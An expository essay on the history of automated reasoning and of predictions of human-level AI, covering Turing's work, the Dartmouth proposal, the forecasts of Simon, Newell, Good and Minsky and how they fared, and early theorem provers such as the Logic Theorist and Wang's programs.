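# Predictions of General Machine Reasoning: Why Past Ones Failed and What Present Ones Rest On

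## What is automated reasoning, and why did AI research begin with it?

Automated reasoning is the use of computers to draw conclusions from premises. Most of the work has gone into proving theorems in mathematics and logic, where the premises are explicit and a conclusion either follows from them or does not. Artificial intelligence (AI) research grew up around this work in the 1950s, but many of its founders wanted a machine that could reason about any subject, as a person can. Several of them predicted when such a machine would exist, and those dates passed without one. Judging those forecasts, and the ones researchers make today, requires some understanding of what mechanical reasoning is and exactly what the early researchers claimed.

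### Reasoning by rule

To reason, in the sense that matters here, is to move from premises to a conclusion by rules. Here is a proof in three lines:

1. If the fuse blows, the pump stops.
2. The fuse blows.
3. The pump stops.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises. Line 3 follows by modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". A program can check this without any knowledge of fuses. It splits line 1 into the part after "if" and the part after the comma, compares the first part with line 2 and the second with line 3, letter by letter, and accepts the proof because both match. The result would be the same with nonsense words in place of "fuse" and "pump". If the fuse is actually intact, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion may well be false. The rule guarantees only that true premises never lead to a false conclusion, a property called soundness.

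A formal system generalises the example. It consists of a language with exact rules for what counts as a sentence, sentences accepted from the start (the axioms), and rules such as modus ponens for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences in the list.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) defines the term to include mechanising any kind of inference, though in practice it has come to mean deduction of this strict sort. A typical program starts from a set of assumptions and a conclusion to prove. It stops when it finds a proof, detects that none exists, or runs out of time or memory. Checking a finished proof is easy, but finding one is much harder because at every point many rules apply to many lines and most of the results are useless.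 In one of the encyclopedia's small exercises, which has three premises, a program that combines everything with everything reaches its goal at line 21, while one that always builds on its latest result gets there at line 8. Research problems can need hundreds of thousands of steps.

### How mechanical reasoning became a definite project

The ambition to mechanize reasoning is much older than the computer. In 1685 the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a method by which people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right, in ethics and metaphysics as well as mathematics. In 1869 the logician William Stanley Jevons designed a "logic piano". The user entered simple statements about four terms on its keys, and its display showed which combinations of the terms were consistent with those statements. Nobody yet had a general account of what a mechanical method could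 and could not do.

By the 1920s mathematicians needed a definition of "method". David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote in 1928 that the main problem of mathematical logic was the decision problem, which was to find a method that takes any formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some") and determines whether it is provable. They expected such a method to exist. Anyone who found it could simply present it, but proving that there was none would require first defining what counts as a method.

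The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an algorithm, informally, as a finite list of exact instructions that produces the desired result in a finite number of steps, that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper, and that requires no insight or ingenuity. The last condition is imprecise, since "ingenuity" is no more exact than "method".

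The English mathematician Alan Turing got round this by looking at what a person does when calculating by rote. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) observed that a human calculator can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and be in only a limited number of relevant states of mind. The work breaks down into steps that each change at most one symbol or shift attention a short distance. A simple device can carry out these steps. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal conditions, and a table that fixes, for every condition and every symbol under the reading head, what to write, which way to move and which condition to enter next. Turing contended that such a machine can carry out any calculation a person can do by rote.

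Turing then showed that one machine can do the work of any other, given the right program. Anyone can write out a machine's table as a string of letters, and the letters as digits. His table for a machine that prints 010101 and so on without end becomes a 47-digit number. A particular machine, which he called universal, can read such a description from its tape and produce whatever the described machine would have produced. After 1936, then, anyone who wanted a reasoning machine could write a program for a universal computer instead of inventing special machinery.

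The American logician Alonzo Church had published a definition that looked very different a few months earlier, and Turing proved that the two were equivalent. The claim that they capture everything an algorithm can do is now called the Church-Turing thesis. No one can prove it, because the idea of an algorithm is informal, but the agreement between such different definitions is good evidence for it. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the period, had found Church's definition unsatisfactory and seems to have accepted the thesis only when he saw Turing's.

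Turing's paper contained one encouraging result about reasoning and one discouraging one. He described a machine that finds every provable formula of first-order logic. Each proof comes down to a series of choices between two options, so the possible proofs can be numbered, and the machine works through them in order. If a formula has a proof, the machine eventually reaches it.

But if a formula has no proof, the machine runs forever, and the user can't tell at any point whether a proof is still to come. Turing proved that no machine can decide for every formula whether it is provable, so the decision problem has no solution. He showed how to construct, for any computing machine, a formula that is provable exactly when that machine eventually prints a 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which is impossible. A short modern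 argument shows why. Suppose a program could correctly determine whether any given program ever prints a 0. Someone could then write a program that obtains the verdict on itself and does the opposite, printing a 0 if the verdict is "never" and printing none if the verdict is "at some point". Either way the verdict is wrong. Hilbert and Ackermann cut their optimistic sentence from the 1938 edition of their book.

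This result rules out a procedure that always returns an answer. It does not prove that machines cannot reason as humans do, as people sometimes think, because nobody has shown that human mathematicians have such a procedure either. The result left open the practical question of whether a program could find the interesting proofs early, without working through every candidate in turn. People could start testing that once electronic computers existed.

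### The Dartmouth proposal

On 31 August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer's work on such questions. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped to design its 701 computer. Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, at a cost of $13,500. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, it contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological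 and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called the grant a "modest gamble" on ideas that were still hard to grasp clearly.

The study was to rest on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". Given Turing's universal machine, the last part is not very controversial, because a computer can run any process that someone can spell out as exact steps. Nearly all the risk is in the claim that intelligence can be described so precisely. In 1955 nobody had such a description of how to understand a sentence or recognise a face, and the four men did not claim to have one.

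They set out seven topics: programming computers, using language, networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the part that randomness plays in creative thought. They thought that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer. A later section explains why that looked reasonable to able people. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to imitate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Later forecasters kept returning to the question of what was holding the field back.

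A mailing list for the project included a working definition of its goal: to make a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The definition concerns behaviour and leaves open how the machine produces it. It covers a program that does one clever thing as well as one that does everything. McCarthy came to call the larger goal "Human Level Artificial Intelligence", a phrase that appears in the sketch of his career in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012). Human-level AI here means a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, which many writers now call artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

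### Why logic, mathematics and chess came first

AI researchers began with proofs and board games. Shannon had already argued for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, which he presented to a convention of radio engineers in March 1949. The rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The game is not trivial, but it did not look out of reach, and its separate pieces and squares suit a digital machine. Most people also think that playing well takes thought, so success would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

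Proofs have most of the same advantages. "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is right, and proving a theorem in a formal system meets this standard. A researcher can tell at once whether a theorem-proving program has worked, which isn't possible with a program that writes essays. A few axioms and a formula also took up little room even in the memory of a 1950s computer, and the machine needed no camera and no knowledge of the world. The proposal also noted that trying all possible answers in order is very inefficient, which is the weakness of Turing's queue of proofs.

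These reasons of convenience would justify starting with logic even if logic had little to do with the rest of the mind. But the founders also suspected that logic was central to thinking. In the proposal, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, some for drawing inferences and others for making guesses. If so, a program that proves theorems is already a small working piece of a general mind, and enlarging it is mostly a matter of adding rules. McCarthy and colleagues admitted that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples. It was the weakest reason for starting with logic, but the hopes for a general reasoner depended on it the most.

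The four disagreed about where to begin. Shannon remarked in his part of the proposal that discussions of mechanised intelligence tended to focus on the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed starting with simple creatures in simple surroundings and working up. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an internal model of its environment and try out actions there before acting. But the approaches that began from the brain had produced few results. Rochester, who had been simulating networks of neurons on IBM's computers, reported that too many links between neural activity and problem solving were still unknown. Work based on logic soon produced results. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had developed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of elementary logic.

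### One field, any field, and by what date

Much of the confusion about the predictions that followed comes from confusing the claim that a machine can reason in a particular field with the claim that it can reason in general. A single working program is enough to establish the first claim. In 1997, William McCune reported that his program EQP had settled whether three particular equations are enough to yield all the laws of Boolean algebra (the algebra of "and", "or" and "not"). The logician Alfred Tarski and many of his students had tried to answer this question and failed. Part of EQP's strength came from routines built specially for expressions whose terms can be reordered and regrouped freely, as in addition. Those routines help greatly with equations of that type, but they would not help a program plan a journey.

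The claim that a machine can reason in any field is far stronger than the claim that it can reason in one, and a single success does little to establish it. Newell noted in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that the history of AI could be written in terms of the tasks that programs had come to perform, such as games, theorem proving and medical diagnosis. But the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing problems, recognising things and acquiring knowledge, largely cut across those tasks. A program can perform one task with functions so specialised that nothing carries over to the next. The Dartmouth conjecture was a general claim, covering every feature of intelligence, though it was qualified with "in principle".

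The claim that machines will reason in any field by a given date is stronger still. It requires an estimate of how much work remains, which is difficult when nobody can list the unsolved parts of the problem. A missed deadline does not refute the Dartmouth conjecture, though a long run of them suggests that forecasters have misjudged the difficulty. The 1955 proposal set no date for a machine with general intelligence, and its only deadline was for a "significant advance" that summer. Rochester, who hoped to make a machine show originality, thought that either copying the brain or working on real problems that call for originality "would probably eventually succeed". He added that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take".

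## What did researchers predict, and how did it turn out?

Rochester would not say how many years or generations it might take to give a machine originality. Several people in and around the field were less careful. Muehlhauser (2016), studying old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research and grant-making organisation, checked many of the best-known ones against the original publications and found that later accounts often differed. The table uses the original wording where it survives. "Missed" means that the event had not happened by the deadline, even if it happened later.

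| Who | When | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | After five minutes, no more than a "70 per cent. chance of making the right identification" in the imitation game | About 2000 | Missed; language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Turing | 1950 | People will speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" | 2000 | Hard to measure; probably missed |
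| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed; 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Too vague to score |
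| Simon and Newell | 1957 | "Most theories in psychology" will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | 1967 | Missed for programs; the rest is too vague |
| Good | 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Gelernter | 1960 | Machines "proving interesting theorems in number theory" | 1963 | Missed |
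| Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | None exact; Minsky died in 2016 | Had not happened by 2016 |
| Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an "explosive development in science" | 1978 | Missed |
| McCarthy, as Hans Moravec told it in 1988 | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
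| Minsky | 1967 | "Few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "Within a generation", so the 1990s | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| McCarthy | 1977 | Human-like AI will take "five to 500 years" | 1982 to 2477 | Open |

### Turing's estimate for the year 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine posing as a person, and then says which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers could make a computer play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. The machine would have to win only three games in ten, whereas it would win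 five if the interrogator guessed. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure is a forecast of how far machines would have got by about 2000, separate from the test itself, although people often quote it as the pass mark.

No machine is known to have met Turing's prediction by 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 members of an online panel and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was the human. GPT-4.5 is a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions. When it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73 per cent of games. They were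 therefore right in 27 per cent, far below the 70 per cent maximum Turing had predicted.

GPT-4.5 did much worse without the persona, winning 36 per cent of its games. That is well short of parity with people but still enough to meet Turing's forecast. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules, won 23 per cent overall and 27 per cent among the online panel. The panel result is within three points of Turing's figure, which suggests that he set a fairly low bar. Interrogators relied on small talk in 61 per cent of games.

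Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The model was the older GPT-4, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But participants took more than five minutes to decide, and a short limit may well favor the machine, so there is reason to doubt that language models had fully passed the test by 2025. Turing specified five minutes in his forecast, however, so it did come true, about a quarter of a century late.

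Turing also estimated the computer's storage capacity at about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the machine then running at Manchester. Llama 3.1, the other model that interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study could not reliably tell from a person, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at one binary digit each, storing them would take about 400 times the capacity Turing estimated.

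Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. There is no agreed way to measure this, but it had probably not come true by the 1990s. When Simon told the magazine *Omni* in 1994 that computers think, his interviewer answered that people find this harder to accept than the idea that thinking can be explained.

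### Simon and Newell's four predictions for 1967

The most famous forecasts in AI come from an after-dinner speech that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to running organisations. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) described the content as their joint work.

Simon's reasoning, according to long extracts on the economics blog Conversable Economist, was that operations research could handle well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known technique, but that most decisions executives face are not like that. Programs had begun to solve problems by heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success, and Simon thought people handled ill-structured problems the same way. His evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that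 had learned to tell a written O from an A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers, several that could play rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music. He warned that successful examples were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years and one with no date, that in "a visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds.

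Chess is the only one of the four predictions with a clear test. Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He reported that the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Simon later pointed out that another program, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon beat Dreyfus himself. In May 1997, as Scientific American recounts, IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list that October, noted that the official title had not been at stake.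 That matters little, and the prediction came true after forty years instead of ten.

The second prediction is hard to judge because "important" and "discover" are open to interpretation, but on any reading it had not come true by 1967. Claims of success came early. Dreyfus recounts that W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority, praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The theorem was that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Pappus already knew the proof around AD 300. Gelernter himself predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which did not happen. Sullivan's best candidate for fulfilling the second prediction is the result on Boolean algebra that McCune's program EQP proved in 1996, though he adds that the program did not discover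 the statement, which a mathematician had posed in the 1930s. On a generous reading, then, the second prediction came true 29 years late. A stricter reader might count only the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026.

Simon's music prediction can't be scored because he didn't specify which critics had to agree, or how many. In the same speech, he mentioned that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's output aesthetically interesting, so on a weak reading the event had nearly happened before he predicted it. Later, in an informal trial, he played records of computer-composed music to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and the musicians found them interesting. This is some evidence, but it falls far short of critics agreeing that the music had "considerable aesthetic value".

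The fourth prediction was that by 1967 most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer ...". The first part was wrong. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* reports that as late as 1969 nobody at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one would expect early converts, was simulating thought on the centre's computer. In an average week in 1965–66 the staff ran that machine for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Most of Simon's own departmental colleagues in Pittsburgh also resisted the idea of modelling thought as a program. It spread in the late 1970s, when psychologists got small computers of their own. The second part is hard to test because it could cover almost any theory that treats the mind as processing information, and nobody has said how to count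 those.

Simon judged his own predictions much more kindly. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview by Stewart (1994), he maintained that everything except chess had happened within the ten years, though he admitted that one could quibble about "most" in the psychology prediction. But he had also softened the wording. He had originally predicted that a computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem", but now said only that it would prove "a significant mathematical theorem". Music of "considerable aesthetic value" had become music "of aesthetic interest". He named no theorem. On chess he conceded that he was off "by a factor of four" and blamed how little effort people had put into it. He also said that it would take 40 years in all, and Deep Blue's victory came 40 years after the prediction.

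The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he ironically offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell summarized his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each in turn. Bellman had complained that nobody should write about machines that think, learn and create without defining those terms. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply those words to humans.

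Simon stood by his predictions. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a colleague who often discussed the chess forecast with him remembered him also arguing that science needs such predictions because they motivate a field to pursue important goals. That may be true, and it is a good reason to announce a goal, but if Simon chose the ten-year deadline partly for its effect, the deadline is weaker evidence of what he expected.

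### Good's moving dates and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave four estimates in eleven years, all of which Muehlhauser quotes. In 1959 Good guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, which he thought likely, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 1972 and 1989. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion", after which people could hand every problem of science and technology to machines.

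In 1962 he predicted that the explosion would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and spent only the last million of them on human forms. He therefore thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that.

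Good's 1965 article defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that people still use. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he estimated that it would happen in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate. He deserves some credit for stating margins of error, which few of the others did, but 2004, the latest date in his 1970 range, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

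Minsky's two statements are looser. The one from 1961 contains the word "may", so strictly speaking nothing could refute it. But in 1967 he was "convinced" that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is 25 or 30 years, so this should have happened in the 1990s. By then computers could beat nearly everyone at chess, but they still could not do many other intellectual tasks, such as holding an ordinary conversation.

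### Two quotations that need correcting

In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a man can do. He still expected people to keep jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, solving some kinds of problems that nobody had reduced to routine, or providing services that depend on meeting face to face. Writers on AI often cite the prediction, usually as proof that he expected machines to replace people by 1980, but it comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is relatively most productive. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at moving earth. If there are not enough machines for both jobs, more gets done when the machines keep the books and the person moves earth.

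Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. He is right that the passage doesn't predict universal unemployment. But comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines are better at everything, so the context doesn't weaken Simon's widely quoted claim about what machines would be able to do, which proved badly wrong by 1980. His list of the jobs people would keep has been much more accurate.

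The other quotation should probably be left out. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. According to the quotation, it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and within months of reaching that point its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky immediately denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later he still maintained that Darrach had made the quotation up.

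The rest of Darrach's article is unreliable too, which supports Minsky's account. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never gave Darrach a demonstration because they were changing computers during his visit. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Darrach also reported that other researchers gave an estimate of 15 years, which cannot be checked either. Minsky's own estimate, printed three years earlier, was a generation.

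### The people who expected it to take longer

Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, never expected quick progress. At a 1961 panel discussion, he pointed out that nobody could yet describe the brain exactly enough for a computer to imitate it, and that a machine usually runs far more slowly when it imitates another. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job and groups of components do the work together. He thought inventing it might be very difficult. Today's neural networks resemble that description, though they run on ordinary digital chips.

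In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programs over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they assume linear progress while technology grows exponentially.

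In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership in which people set the goals and computers do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. By that estimate, there would be about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". The study group's date proved too early, but Licklider's argument for the partnership did not depend on it.

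People outside AI were often unconvinced. At the same 1961 panel, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, described the limits of existing programs, and McCarthy told him that his picture was almost completely false because it was static. Minsky added that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. He was willing to bet that the 704 could read print faster than a human. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" and asked how long they would have to wait.

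McCarthy seems to have become cautious late. Writers usually cite his "five to 500 years" as though it had always been his view, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found is a newspaper or magazine piece from 1977. In it, McCarthy said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The next year he gave the same range for domestic robots. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy attributed the disappointments of Dartmouth to AI being harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's wide range in 1970, but the earliest record of Minsky quoting it is from 1981. A range of 5 to 500 years is honest but almost useless as a forecast, since hardly anything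 could prove it wrong.

### How optimistic was the field as a whole?

The individual forecasts are a poor sample of researchers' views. Most early AI papers give no estimate of when machines would match people, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish their expectations.

Predictions were more mixed in a 1972 survey, which asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Donald Michie published the results in 1973. Of the respondents, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50 (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). The first group was wrong by 1992, and the second by 2022, when no system yet matched an adult across nearly all intellectual tasks. Only the largest and most pessimistic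 group could still be right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

He concludes that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how far it went. Both claims seem right. Simon, Minsky and Good did make forecasts that were wrong by decades, and they were prominent enough for others to treat them as speaking for the field, but more than two-thirds of the specialists in the 1972 survey did not share their timetable. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a near prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s centred on selling expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules in one narrow field. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between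 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolated from the growth of computer power, as Ray Kurzweil's better-known dates later were.

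## Why did searching for proofs not lead to general reasoning?

Simon based his 1957 forecasts largely on one program, the Logic Theorist. It worked by proof search, looking for a chain of permitted steps that leads from premises to a conclusion. Moves in chess, the stages of a journey and repairs to a machine are also chains of permitted steps, so a program that searched well in one subject might search well in any other, given the right list of steps.

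### The Logic Theorist

The program worked on *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. Chapter 2 covers propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). The Logic Theorist started with five axioms:

- (p ∨ p) → p
- q → (p ∨ q)
- (p ∨ q) → (q ∨ p)
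- (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r))
- (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r))

It also had a definition, that p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q, and three methods of proof. One of them, substitution, replaces the letters in an axiom or an earlier theorem with other expressions. This method is enough to prove the theorem (p → ¬p) → ¬p. Replacing p with ¬p in the first axiom gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p, and the definition turns ¬p ∨ ¬p into p → ¬p.

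Detachment is modus ponens in reverse. To prove B, the program looks for an accepted theorem of the form A → B, then tries to prove A. Chaining uses the fact that a → b and b → c imply a → c. For example, p → p follows from p → (p ∨ p), an instance of the second axiom, and (p ∨ p) → p, the first axiom.

The search therefore runs backwards from the goal. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) prints the steps by which a 1963 version of the program proved ¬p → ((p ∨ q) → q). The right-hand side of an earlier theorem, (A ∨ B) → (¬A → B), matches this goal if A is p and B is (p ∨ q) → q. That leaves p ∨ ((p ∨ q) → q) to prove, which the program already had on its list. Searching backwards saves work because the program considers only steps that could end at the goal, whereas working forwards from the axioms produces endless theorems, most of them irrelevant to the goal.

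Newell and Simon first tested the design without a computer, by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each carry out part of the program. The program produced its first proof on a computer in August 1956, running on RAND's JOHNNIAC. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2. In proving each theorem it could use all the earlier ones, whether or not it had proved them, which kept the proofs short. For theorem 2.85 it found a more direct proof than Whitehead and Russell's, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him.

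Moews and Shrager have run the 1956 design on a modern computer, probably for the first time on any machine. After they repaired several bugs, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems, which makes the original result of 38 believable. But the failures include theorem 2.31, (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → ((p ∨ q) ∨ r), which means only that the grouping of "or" doesn't matter. The original program stopped after 23 minutes without proving it.

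### Wang's systematic procedure

The logician Hao Wang thought this was a poor result. He spent the summer of 1958 at an IBM laboratory writing three programs for the IBM 704. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reported that one of them had proved about 220 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes. Most of that time went to reading the input and printing, and less than three minutes to calculation. The program proved the 52 theorems given to the Logic Theorist in less than five minutes, with under half a minute of calculation. Theorem 2.45, which had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, took about three seconds, and theorem 2.31 took about six. Some of the difference in speed may come from the hardware, since the Logic Theorist ran on a different computer, the JOHNNIAC. The program's proofs of the 14 theorems that the Logic Theorist missed are better evidence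 that Wang's method was superior.

His method amounts to searching for a counterexample to a formula, which is proved if there is none. Theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, is false only if ¬(p ∨ q) is true and ¬p is false, which means that p ∨ q is false and p is true. But p ∨ q is false only when p and q are both false, so p would have to be both true and false. The formula therefore has no counterexample. Some steps split the problem into two cases, but each step removes one "not", "or" or similar symbol, so the procedure always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

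To prove B by detachment, a program must find some A for which both A and A → B are theorems, and A can be any length. Wang used a form of logic without this rule, in which no line of a proof is more complicated than its conclusion. Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, notes that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and was not meant to follow Whitehead and Russell's style of proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted proofs in that style and were also trying to model how people solve problems. They had dismissed automatic procedures because one they considered would have needed thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient one.

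Wang was right about propositional logic, and he did nearly as well with the next five chapters, which add "every" and "some". There his program proved 139 of 158 theorems, and he identified small changes that would deal with the rest. By July 1960, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, a newer IBM machine had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after he had spent seven hours coding them.

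But Wang's procedure could become impractically slow. One formula in his tests contains "if and only if" 13 times, and each occurrence splits the problem in two, so the full proof has about 16,000 lines. It took the 704 nearly half an hour without printing. At that rate, a similar formula with 30 occurrences would take about seven years.

Wang also tried to make a machine choose theorems worth proving. His program generated formulas, tested them and discarded those that met a few simple definitions of triviality. It printed so many theorems in a few hours that he never analysed them.

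### One method for every problem

After the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon watched people prove theorems and built the methods they saw into the General Problem Solver (1959), a program meant for any subject. Its main technique was means-ends analysis, in which the program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal, which the program treated in the same way.

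The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a good example. Three discs sit on the left-hand peg, the largest at the bottom, and the player must move them to the right-hand peg one at a time without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. The most important difference between this position and the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It cannot move while the other two are on top of it, so the new goal is to get those two to the middle peg. The small disc blocks the medium one, so the small disc must first go to the right-hand peg. Working back from each obstacle in this way gives the first move of a seven-move solution.

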